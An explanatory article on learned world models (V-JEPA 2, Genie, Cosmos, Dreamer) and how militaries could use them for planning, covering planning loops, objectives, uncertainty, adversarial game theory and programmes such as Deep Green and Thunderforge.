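# World Models in Battlefield Planning: How Militaries Could Use and Misuse Learned Simulators

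## What is a world model, and how does it differ from a combat simulation?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change if a person or machine takes a given action. Engineers build world models so that robots, cars and game-playing programs can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Armed forces are interested in the same ability because commanders would like to know where an attack will lead before ordering it, and they can rehearse it on a computer without putting anyone at risk.

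Militaries have rehearsed battles in software for decades, mostly without a learned model of how a battle unfolds. A *combat simulator* is a program in which people have written the rules of movement, weapons and damage by hand. In a *language-model wargame*, a newer practice, language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) play the sides in a conflict or judge its outcome. World models, combat simulators and language-model wargames are easy to confuse because they all turn a proposed action into a forecast, but good results from one are weak evidence that another works. No public evidence shows that a learned world model has guided the use of lethal force.

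### Representing a situation and predicting its change

*Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two functions of a world model: building an internal representation of how the world works, and predicting future states to guide decisions. A *state* is the description of the situation that the model works from. On a battlefield, it might include positions, damage and ammunition.

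Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, illustrates both functions with a pedestrian at a busy street. The pedestrian glances at a car, gets a rough sense of where it is and how fast it is moving, and judges where it will be a moment later, all without calculating a trajectory. The pedestrian then uses that judgement to decide whether to step off the kerb or wait. This link to a choice separates a world model from other forecasts, such as a weather forecast, which is the same whether or not its reader takes an umbrella.

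The formal version has two parts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, write the representation as

$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $e_\theta$ is an encoder with learned parameters $\theta$, and $z_t$ is the resulting state. The prediction is a probability distribution, which in shortened form reads

$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t)$$

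and gives, for the current state and a candidate action $a_t$, the chances of each next state $z_{t+1}$, along with a reward $r_t$ and a safety cost $c_t$. The full version also covers the next observation and events such as the end of the task. Many models predict only some of these.

The state $z_t$ summarizes what the sensors recorded, and it can omit things. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe or dangerous. A pedestrian missed by a car's sensors can at least see the car, whereas an army's opponent is trying to avoid being recorded.

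Researchers disagree about how broadly to define a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept "loosely defined". Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, describe vision researchers who judge a world model by the fidelity of its images and reinforcement-learning researchers who judge it by whether an agent performs better with it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that, for physical world models, understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. Battle planning needs a world model in at least the narrow, action-dependent sense, because a model whose forecast stays the same whatever the commander orders cannot help anyone choose between orders.

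Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term "world model" to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna, published in 1991, learned from both real experience and experience generated by its own model. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning. Their neural networks learned a compressed version of a visual environment, and an agent could then train entirely inside the simulation those networks produced. DeepMind's MuZero matters most for the comparison with combat simulators. The company's earlier Go program, AlphaGo, searched through possible moves using rules that people had supplied, whereas MuZero reached superhuman play without the rules by learning a model that predicted only the quantities needed for planning.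 Over roughly the same years, the Dreamer series trained agents on imagined sequences of compressed states. Ding and colleagues report that its third version solved more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft, without human examples.

### Models that predict images

Current world models fall broadly into two types, based on what they predict. A *generative* model predicts what a camera would record next. It takes an action, such as "the player turned left", and produces a video frame, which becomes part of the input for the next frame.

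Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, is the best-known example. It computed each frame from up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. Using it resembles playing a video game, but game studios write code for gravity, collisions and lighting, while Genie has "no game engine running in the background", according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. If a ball rolls when the player bumps it, that is because training on video adjusted the network until a rolling ball was the likely next image. The training video had no action labels. Instead, the training process grouped the changes between frames and built a vocabulary of actions from those patterns, according to Tran.

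Google announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026, with sound, better physics and steering by its Gemini models (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). On 18 November, it announced access for subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), cites The Verge as saying that a Genie 4 scene stays coherent for at most two minutes, twice as long as in the trial version of Genie 3. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*.

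Two minutes is very short for a battle, even if it is long for a video generator. Genie 3 also had limits that are even more directly relevant to military use. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) lists three: users could do little but move around, the model could not reproduce real places with geographic accuracy, and complex interaction between several agents remained a research problem. The last two matter because a battle consists of many agents interacting in a real place. Google has since worked on part of this, and heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports an extension of Genie to real locations from Street View, but looking right does not make a street accurate enough for a gunner to use as a map.

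NVIDIA's Cosmos also began as a video predictor but is now harder to classify. The technical report *Cosmos 3* (June 2026) describes one network that handles language, images, video, audio and actions together; NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page still listed that version in August. The training set held nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos, and Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) identifies the action data from humans and robots as the difference from an ordinary video generator. An action here is the change in position and orientation of a vehicle, a camera, a robot or a person's head and hands from one moment to the next, plus the state of the grip. None of these corresponds to an order to a battalion. Developers can train Cosmos further for new tasks, but to train it on battalion orders they would need records of many such orders and of what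 followed.

### Models that predict an abstract state

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, argues that predicting images wastes a model's capacity on details, such as every leaf on a tree, that nobody can predict and few decisions depend on. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a list of numbers that encodes the scene, without producing an image.

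In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta built such a model in two stages. They first hid blocks of video and trained a network to predict, from the rest, the code that a slowly updated copy of its encoder assigns to the hidden part. The training error is the distance between the predicted code and the assigned one. An encoder that gave every video the same code would have zero error but be useless, so the procedure includes safeguards to prevent this. This stage used more than a million hours of internet video and taught the network how scenes tend to develop, but not what a particular action does.

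In the second stage, the team added actions to the training data. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with seven numbers at each step that recorded the change in the arm's position, orientation and grip. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It brought the gripper to within four centimetres of its target in reaching tests and could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. The researchers capped each planned movement at about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them were less reliable.

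Most of the training data was passive footage, with only a small supply of recorded actions. That mix may suit militaries, which have a great deal of footage but far fewer clean records of an action paired with its result. Tran reports early benchmarks in which JEPA models needed between 1.5 and 6 times less training data than generative ones for comparable performance, though it is unsettled whether the advantage holds at larger scale.

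Omissions from an abstract state are harder to discover than flaws in a picture, because there is no picture to inspect. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that the codes in V-JEPA 2 held little usable detail about the local layout of a scene, and traced this to an error measure that counted only the hidden blocks during training. After they scored the visible blocks as well, enlarged the model and added data, the error of depth estimates on an indoor benchmark fell from 0.682 to 0.307, and the robot's success rate at grasping rose by 20%. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) examines the common method of training a model to predict the code of a single next frame. It proves that this target cannot contain velocity, whatever the encoder, because a still image contains none. Such a representation could show where a car is but not how fast it is moving. The paper fixes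 this by giving the state separate parts for pose and motion, which also improved planning.

### Combat simulators, digital twins and language-model wargames

A *digital twin* is a digital copy of one particular object or process, such as a ship's engine, updated with live readings from the original. These four kinds of system differ in what people build in and what the system takes from data.

| | What people supply | What comes from data |
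|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | Training data, the form of the state, usually the set of actions | How the state changes under each action |
| Combat simulator | Rules for movement, weapons and damage; terrain; forces | Nothing, unless analysts fitted some of the numbers to past records |
| Digital twin | A model of one object or process | The current condition of that object |
| Language-model wargame | A written scenario, roles, often a list of permitted moves | Patterns in a very large body of text |

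The rules in a combat simulator may be wrong, but they are explicit. Somebody decided how fast a tank crosses mud and what chance a missile has of hitting at three kilometres, and an analyst who doubts either number can find it, change it and run the battle again. In a learned model, the corresponding knowledge is spread over millions or billions of weights. Wang and colleagues write that a physics simulator is valid under assumptions that can be stated, while assurance for a learned simulator depends on its data and on how far they generalise. A learned model also does not inherit the checking done on weapons simulation software. According to Tran, the software behind nuclear, aerodynamic and hypersonic weapons is narrow and classified, and its owners have checked it against decades of test results.

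Adding AI to a hand-built combat simulator can confuse the distinction. A program can play the simulator millions of times and learn which orders tend to win. It learns a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. People still wrote the underlying model of combat, as they did the rules of Go for AlphaGo, and the policy wins under those rules. A network trained to imitate a combat simulator, perhaps because the network runs faster, is a mixed case. It meets Wang and colleagues' definition of a world model because it predicts the results of actions, but it models the simulator, errors included, and learns nothing about war beyond what its developers built into the simulator.

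A digital twin depends on readings from the vehicle it represents, so an army can keep twins of its own vehicles but not of the enemy's.

Researchers disagree about whether language-model wargames count as world models. Chu and colleagues include text-based simulation among the things researchers call world models, and Ding and colleagues cite evidence that language models hold some knowledge of space and time. Wang and colleagues are stricter, counting a general-purpose model only to the extent that it predicts how actions change an environment and those predictions inform a decision. A language model that judges the effects of a naval blockade arguably meets that condition. The better reason to keep the categories separate is that a language model's forecasts draw on what people wrote about wars, including memoirs and fiction, and the ships and ammunition in its wargame may exist only as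 words in a transcript. Products can still combine the two. According to 凤凰网, Genie 4 uses a Gemini language model to plan and guide events during the simulation while Genie generates the scene, which the developers call a hybrid world model.

### Where a forecast enters military decisions

Officers usually compare *courses of action*, the military term for the candidate plans a commander chooses from, rather than single actions. A brigade that has to cross a river might weigh an assault on the bridge against a quieter crossing at a ford upstream. Either plan is far larger than what the technical literature calls an action. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from steps a quarter of a second long, so a plan that takes a day would need about 350,000 of them, unless the model used much coarser units, such as "the second company moves to the ridge". Someone has to choose those units and decide what the state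 records about each company, and both choices limit what the model can predict.

A *decision-support system* is software that advises a person, who then decides. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A world model could be part of either. For example, a forecast that a truck will reach a crossroads in two minutes might be shown to a staff officer, or used directly to time a strike that no person reviews. Tran expects world models to help drones steer by their own sensors when an enemy jams GPS. A drone that uses a world model only for this, while a person picks the target and orders the attack, is not an autonomous weapon.

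## How does a machine choose an action by predicting its results?

To choose an action, a system has to predict what would follow from several different actions and compare the results. A single forecast, such as that a truck will reach a crossroads in two minutes, is not enough to decide what to do about the truck. The *planner* makes the comparison and picks an action, and the *objective* is the score it uses to rank the predicted outcomes. Chu and colleagues treat both as separate from the world model, which only supplies the predictions. A planner can therefore use a combat simulator instead of a world model, and two planners can use the same world model and choose opposite actions.

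### The planning loop

The loop starts when the encoder turns sensor data into an estimate of the present situation, $z_t = e(h_t)$. For a supply convoy, the history $h_t$ might include a truck's radio report from twenty minutes ago, and the state $z_t$ would include an estimate of where that truck is now. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. If the state no longer includes the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. Even a fixed camera can cause problems. In the experiments with V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model for robot arms, the base of the arm was often out of the picture, so the image was not enough to determine which way the arm's commands would move it. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

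The planner then proposes candidate plans. It cannot try every possible plan because the number grows exponentially with plan length. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans and a million six-step plans. A common shortcut is the *cross-entropy method*, in which the planner draws a batch of plans at random, scores them, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from plans similar to those. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the settings for DINO-WM, a world model that works from images, on a test task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. In each of 30 rounds, the planner draws 300 plans of 25 small movements each and keeps the best 30, so it simulates 9,000 plans before anything moves.

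Each imagined future is a *rollout*. The model takes the current state and the plan's first action and gives $p(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state, reward and safety cost. For the convoy, the reward $r_t$ might be supplies delivered and the cost $c_t$ a lost truck. The planner draws one next state from this distribution, feeds it back into the model with the second action, and repeats this to the end of the plan. The model receives no real observations during the rollout, so an early error carries over into later steps.

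The objective turns the rollouts of a plan into a single number. A simple version is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \left(r_{t+k} - \lambda\, c_{t+k}\right)\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its possible futures, and $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels out.

Many robot planners do not use explicit rewards or costs. V-JEPA 2-AC is given a picture of the desired result and scores each plan by the distance between the code for that picture and the code the model predicts for the end of the plan. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that in planners of this kind, only the distance affects how plans are ranked. The distance can be a crude measure. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a simple version that averages squared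 differences over 256 image patches with equal weight, so a patch of empty table counts as much as the patch containing the object.

Finally, the system carries out the first action of the best plan, takes a new observation and starts again, a method engineers call *model-predictive control*. Some planners replan less often. DINO-WM's planner carries out its whole plan before replanning, and gets at most three rounds per task. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction, because a real observation replaces the imagined state, but it takes time. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to compute each action. An early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, which predicts video, needed four minutes per action on the same graphics card, even though it tested only a tenth as many candidate plans. At that rate, picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere would have taken over an hour.

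Replanning also helps only while there is still a choice to make. A convoy halfway along a valley road with no turnings cannot switch to another route, however often it observes and replans.

### What the objective decides

Suppose ten trucks have to take supplies to a base by one of two roads. Each truck can carry 10 tonnes on the valley road but only 8 on the hill road, which is steep. If the convoy runs into trouble on either road, it loses half its trucks and their loads. The model predicts a 20% chance of trouble in the valley and a 10% chance in the hills.

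| | Valley road | Hill road |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery without trouble (80% / 90%) | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Delivery with trouble (20% / 10%) | 50 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| Expected delivery | 90 tonnes | 76 tonnes |
| Expected loss | 1 truck | 0.5 trucks |
| Score if a lost truck counts as 10 tonnes | **80** | 71 |
| Score if a lost truck counts as 40 tonnes | 50 | **56** |

The reward here is the number of tonnes delivered, and the cost is the number of trucks lost. The weight $\lambda$ is the number of tonnes the commander would give up to save one truck and its crew. The planner picks the valley road if $\lambda$ is 10 and the hill road if it is 40. The choice switches at 28, where $90 - \lambda$ equals $76 - 0.5\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ does not change the predictions, and no amount of data about the two roads could settle what $\lambda$ should be. An officer who sees only "recommended: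 valley road" cannot tell that the recommendation depends on $\lambda$.

Military planners had trouble assigning values to outcomes long before machine learning. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, a monograph from a US Army staff school, considers how a staff could put numbers on its own plans and the enemy's. According to Cantwell, filling in the resulting table is harder than solving it, because an army has no equivalent of a company's bottom line and Army doctrine had no method for assigning what the monograph calls "military worth". Cantwell proposes a ten-step procedure, but it still depends on the commander's understanding of the situation. A world model would not remove that dependence, because someone still has to define a good result for the planning software.

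Averaging is also a choice. It treats a one-in-five chance of losing five trucks as equal to the certain loss of one, but a commander with no replacements may not consider them equal. A rule against any route with more than a 15% chance of losing half the convoy would exclude the valley at every value of $\lambda$.

### Chance and ignorance

A model that predicts a 20% chance of trouble may have learned from thousands of trips along the valley, one in five of which ran into trouble. Or it may have learned from a handful of trips in another season, too few to support the estimate. Randomness in the world itself is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called *epistemic*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) explains that epistemic uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data.

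The method separates chance from ignorance by training several networks (five were enough) on different random resamples of the same data. Each network predicts a spread of outcomes, which represents chance. Disagreement between the networks represents ignorance, because networks that fit the same data can still differ where the data run out. The planner then makes many copies of the current state and uses one of the networks to simulate each copy forward, so the predicted futures vary because of both chance and ignorance. On a simulated running robot, this approach performed as well as a leading method that had no world model, with about an eighth of the experience.

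Suppose that five such networks put the chance of trouble in the valley at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. The average is still 20%, so with a truck at 10 tonnes the valley still scores 80 and beats the hills, which score 71. But the individual networks give the valley scores from 95 down to 50, and the lowest is well below the hills' score. Sending a scout or talking to last week's drivers might show which network is closest, but not whether this particular convoy will run into trouble. A planner that separates these two kinds of uncertainty can therefore flag plans that need more information first, or lower the scores of plans on which the networks disagree.

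Disagreement is a less reliable warning in models that predict abstract states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of world model used in the Dreamer series on four simulated movement tasks. The networks' disagreement was a good guide to errors in a single step, but not to the error that accumulated over a long rollout. Rollouts that began in an unfamiliar state tended to drift towards familiar ones, where the networks agreed again even though the real system would have ended up somewhere else. When the familiar states were also the rewarding ones, the predicted reward could be too high. The researchers saw the drift in plots of the rollouts and describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. For the convoy, an imagined trip on an unknown road could gradually turn into a trip on a well-known safe one.

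*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) attributes a similar failure to uncertainty measures that are calculated from the prediction itself, and so stay low even in situations missing from the model's training data. Its method attaches a measure of uncertainty to each predicted state and lets it accumulate along the rollout. In tests on four kinds of world model, this measure responded to a changed environment and to drifting rollouts, while earlier measures barely changed or changed in the wrong direction.

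### An opponent who predicts back

The convoy's trouble has so far behaved like the weather. An enemy chooses where to be. If $b_t$ stands for the enemy's action, the prediction becomes

$$p(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t, b_t)$$

and the planner controls only $a_t$. Game theorists call the general case a *partially observable stochastic game*. As *SOM* (2026) defines it, the next state depends on the joint action of all the players, and each player has its own reward and its own observations. The planner therefore needs a second prediction, of $b_t$, while the enemy may be trying to predict $a_t$.

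Suppose that the enemy can watch only one road at a time and has so far split its time equally between them. The convoy meets trouble only on the watched road, with a 40% chance in the valley and 20% in the hills, where trucks are harder to find. With a lost truck at 10 tonnes, the convoy's scores are:

| | Enemy watches the valley | Enemy watches the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes the valley road | 60 | 100 |
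| Convoy takes the hill road | 80 | 62 |

The rows average to the earlier scores of 80 and 71, and a planner that relies on those averages sends every convoy through the valley. Once the enemy notices, it stops splitting its time and concentrates on the valley, where the score falls to 60. The hill road then looks better, until the enemy moves there too. More data from past trips would not help, because those trips took place before the enemy reacted.

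The game-theoretic solution is to choose the road at random. If the convoy takes the valley on about 31% of its trips, it averages roughly 74 whichever road the enemy watches. This solution assumes that the enemy gains exactly what the convoy loses, so both sides put the same value on a truck. An enemy that cares only about destroying trucks, or about making a single convoy turn back on camera, would have different payoffs, which the planner would have to infer from the enemy's behaviour.

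Bainbridge (2016) works through a real example in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*. In early 1943, a Japanese fleet had to make a three-day voyage from Rabaul to Lae, passing either north or south of the island of New Britain. A storm would hide the fleet for the first day on the northern route, and American aircraft guarding the wrong route would lose a day switching to the other. If the aircraft guarded the north, the fleet faced two days of attack on either route. If they guarded the south, it faced one day of attack on the northern route and three on the southern.

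Unlike in the truck example, the two sides' reasoning about each other settles on one answer. The northern route was never worse for the fleet and sometimes better, so the Americans could expect the fleet to take it and guard the north. Both sides did go north, and the fleet lost all its troop transports even though it had made the best choice in the table. The Japanese also hoped that a northern course would disguise their destination. The table leaves out this motive, and American radio intercepts had already revealed the destination.

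Officers were discussing such tables in the 1950s. Under US doctrine, a commander was to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was *able* to do. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) compared this doctrine with John von Neumann's theory of games and called the doctrine conservative. In the truck example, a commander who considered only the worst case would always choose the hill road, because its worst score is 62 and the valley road's is 60. That choice is safe, but its worst score is 12 points below the random mix's score. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, which condenses a study for the US Navy, analyzes a larger version in which one side distributes ships and escorts over several routes and the other distributes its submarines.

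All these tables require knowing in advance both sides' options and the result of each combination. A learned model has to get this from data, much of which the enemy hides. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes a model that predicts, in text, what one player of the strategy game will observe next. The game conceals distant enemy units, so the current view does not fully determine what the enemy's side will look like later. Adding earlier observations improved the predictions but did not remove the problem.

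The experiments in *SOM* draw opponents from a set of strategies that the researchers chose in advance, including some adaptive ones. A real enemy can invent a strategy outside that set. Chu and colleagues add that, in social settings, people's beliefs about a situation change it. For example, an enemy who expects the convoy in the valley goes there, which makes the valley dangerous.

### Three uses of a model, and what each leaves to inspect

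Wang and colleagues distinguish using a world model to plan during an operation from using it beforehand to train a policy on imagined experience, and from using it to judge plans made by something else. The differences matter a good deal to anyone who has to approve a decision or investigate it afterwards.

A system that plans as it goes can log its starting state, the candidates it compared, and the predicted result and score of each. An investigator could then see that the hill road was considered and lost by nine points, or change $\lambda$ and run the comparison again. But nobody will read 9,000 rollouts per decision, and if the model predicts abstract states, there are no images to inspect. Video rollouts are easier to check, but Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can hide a physical mistake.

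Training on imagined experience lets a system make its predictions before it has to act. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which uses its world model to generate 16-step rollouts and trains two networks on them. The critic learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, including reward beyond the sixteenth step, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. When the system acts for real, the actor picks an action directly, without comparing possible futures.

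Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned in this way to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned only from recorded play, without practising in the game itself. Armed forces have a fairly obvious reason to want this, since they cannot fight a war repeatedly for practice.

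A trained policy is quick, but it records only a state and an action for each decision, with no list of rejected alternatives and no forecast. Developers can keep the training material, and the Dreamer 4 team converted imagined sequences back into video. Developers can also run the world model afterwards to see what it predicts for the action the policy took, but the policy did not use that prediction to choose. Errors in the world model can persist in the policy even after developers remove the model. The value of $\lambda$ is also built into the policy network's weights. A commander who decides that crews matter more than the developers assumed can give a planner a new value, whereas a policy normally needs retraining.

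When a world model judges a plan from another source, such as a document written by a staff officer, the plan exists separately from the prediction, so a reader can compare the two. *IFPV* (2026) proposes a military version, in which a customised world model opposes plans written by language models.

The best measurements come from robotics. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a world model on six robot policies, using 90 recorded sessions for each. The model received only the opening view and the policy's actions, and the language model GPT-5 judged from the generated video whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates followed the real ones almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.983. This is strong evidence that a world model can rank familiar kinds of robot policy without running the robot again.

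*DreamTrue* (2026) tested world models on 240 action sequences for two-armed robots, using a physics simulator as the reference. The baseline models often showed the robot completing a task when its grasp had failed in the simulator, and they overestimated success most where success was rare. The paper's own model, which had extra training to make it follow the given actions, cut the average error in success rates from about 13 percentage points to 7.

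Even a good match holds only for the policies tested. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Military plans often aim to surprise, and a plan that no enemy has seen before is probably missing from the training data too.

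## What would armed forces use such predictions for, and what have they built?

A brigade headquarters and a drone both have to predict the results of their actions, but the headquarters has hours to compare plans involving thousands of people, while the drone may have a fraction of a second to choose between two turns. Armed forces have worked on predicting the results of headquarters plans for decades, mostly with hand-built combat simulators and more recently with language models. Learned world models suit drone control better than headquarters planning, because drone control resembles the robot tasks on which researchers have tested them.

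### Deep Green

In 2007, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited companies to build a planning aid called Deep Green. John Surdu, the colonel in charge, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned a plan before anyone could carry it out. According to AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, staffs traditionally prepared only one or two courses of action with a few variations, because people cannot keep track of many more. When the enemy did something the staff had not planned for, the commander had to improvise. Surdu wanted officers to sketch many options for every side in advance and have software work out where each combination might lead.

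An officer would draw a plan on a screen and explain it aloud. A component called Commander's Associate would turn the drawing into a plan a computer could simulate, and another, Blitzkrieg, would generate possible futures. During the operation, a third, Crystal Ball, would compare those futures with incoming reports, update their probabilities and alert the staff when a bad one was becoming likely.

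Analysts using the combat simulators of the time ran the same battle hundreds or thousands of times and sorted the results into groups. Surdu said that most of these simulators tended toward the middle of the statistical curve. Blitzkrieg would instead branch into qualitatively different outcomes. If two forces met, one side might collapse quickly in one branch. In another, it might break off the fight, and the winner would have to decide whether to pursue. In a third, both sides might take heavy losses and withdraw. The software would then simulate each branch further.

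The number of branches grows fast: with three options for each side and three outcomes for every pairing, one encounter produces 27 branches, a second produces 729 and a third nearly 20,000. Crystal Ball would remove the branches that events had made improbable and prompt for new options where the remaining ones needed them. Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river by a bridge that the enemy destroys in some branches. If scouts report enemy engineers nearby, those branches become more likely, and the staff can start planning another crossing while the bridge is still standing.

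This resembles a robot's planning loop, except that people propose the candidate plans and make the decision. DARPA's solicitation, quoted at length in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, also asked for Crystal Ball to rate each future for its value and flexibility. Those ratings amount to an objective, so someone would have had to decide what made a future valuable.

Deep Green was a decision-support system built around a combat simulator, Blitzkrieg, which estimated likelihoods using rules of thumb and calculations that people had chosen. DARPA hoped that another component, Crystal Ball, would learn to predict better from data on an ongoing operation, and this was the closest the design came to a learned world model. The agency was more cautious about letting software write plans. "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action," it told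 bidders, but it also planned to fund small efforts in which software would vary the options that officers had drawn.

The first target was to analyse three options for each side and report back within 30 minutes. By the end of the third year-long phase, the target was three minutes. BAE Systems and SAIC won contracts worth $5.2 million and $6.6 million to develop full systems, and DARPA hired a separate company to test them.

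In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), DARPA planned to demonstrate Deep Green against "a live, intelligent enemy" in fiscal year 2011 and to finish moving it into the Army's command systems that year. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) reported that companies had built a prototype and that military operators had tried it in simulated exercises, but it delayed both steps to 2012. Funding was to drop from $13.7 million in 2011 to $4.2 million in 2012, which would be normal for a project near its handover and does not by itself indicate failure. DARPA also softened its claim that Deep Green "will save lives and reduce costs", which it stated as fact in 2010 and as the programme's goal in 2011.

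The drawing tool has the clearest later history. Adapx, a contractor, developed it into Sketch-Thru-Plan, which lets officers place units on a digital map by speaking and drawing. In a 2013 experiment, twelve soldiers experienced with the Army's existing system placed symbols 235% faster with the new one. Army and Marine Corps organisations then began using it for experiments and exercise planning. These results measure how quickly an officer can enter a plan into a computer, not whether Deep Green's simulated battles resembled real ones.

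### Thunderforge and machine-written plans

Thunderforge gives software some of the work that Deep Green left to officers. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes a system that combines language models from Scale AI and Microsoft with Lattice, a data-sharing system from the weapons company Anduril. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters responsible for deterring China and Russia.

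Much of the work of planning is routine and doesn't require predicting a battle. Before moving a division, planners need to know which bridges can carry its tanks, how much cargo a port can unload and where the ammunition is. These facts are stored in old, incompatible computer systems, and staff officers can spend hundreds of hours gathering them. Language models can extract such details from reports and draft planning documents for officers to review.

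Thunderforge is also supposed to run wargames on alternative courses of action. In a release quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the Defense Innovation Unit promises "AI-driven simulations" and "interactive agent-based wargaming". According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents refine proposed plans by simulating them. These descriptions don't explain how the software determines what an attack achieves. The exercise could be a language-model wargame, in which a language model plays each side and another judges who won. Or the agents could send their orders to a combat simulator, in which case the language models only choose the moves and hand-written rules determine the losses.

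Indo-Pacific Command seems to want at least some of the second arrangement. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One that Thunderforge uses modelling and simulation to assess courses of action, and that AI could help evaluate outcomes with physics-based models. In May 2025 the command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. This use is far more limited than directing a war, but it would let the intended users try a prototype within a few months of the contract.

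Thunderforge is an advisory tool and does not issue orders. Scale AI, the vendor, says its tools will be "always under human oversight", but that could describe an officer who rebuilds a draft plan from scratch or one who approves it in a minute.

The Army's research laboratory has a similar project, COA-GPT, which uses generative AI to produce and compare options. Its manager, Amar Marathe, says in the U.S. Army article *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* that the project is arming soldiers with AI rather than replacing them with it. The laboratory calls COA-GPT a scientific platform and runs experiments with soldiers to study how people and AI plan together.

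A less publicised DARPA project may come closer to a learned world model. In answers to bidders, DARPA (2025) discussed an engine that would generate courses of action using "ROMs" made from existing simulations or data sets. In engineering, ROM usually stands for reduced-order model, a fast approximation of a slower model. If a slow simulator lets a staff compare ten plans overnight, an approximation a thousand times faster could let them compare ten thousand.

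When asked about baselines for scoring, DARPA said the fast model would be compared with the original data or simulation. This tests how faithfully the model copies its source. If the original simulator gives a missile a 60% chance of hitting and the true figure is 30%, a copy that predicts 60% would get a perfect score.

One bidder asked whether the engine might later feed into SCEPTER, a DARPA programme that seeks machine-generated strategies to help human planners. The agency replied only that a successful project could have several routes into use. One SCEPTER contractor, Charles River Analytics, received $9.9 million for a second phase after a $4 million first phase. The company says the first phase showed that its method, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, succeeded, and that the strategies it produces could rival human expertise.

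### Ender's Foundry and the January 2026 strategy

On 12 January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, released a strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects" and planned to start them all in fiscal year 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The project devoted to simulation is called Ender's Foundry, apparently after *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy wins what he thinks is a simulated battle and then learns that he was commanding real fleets.

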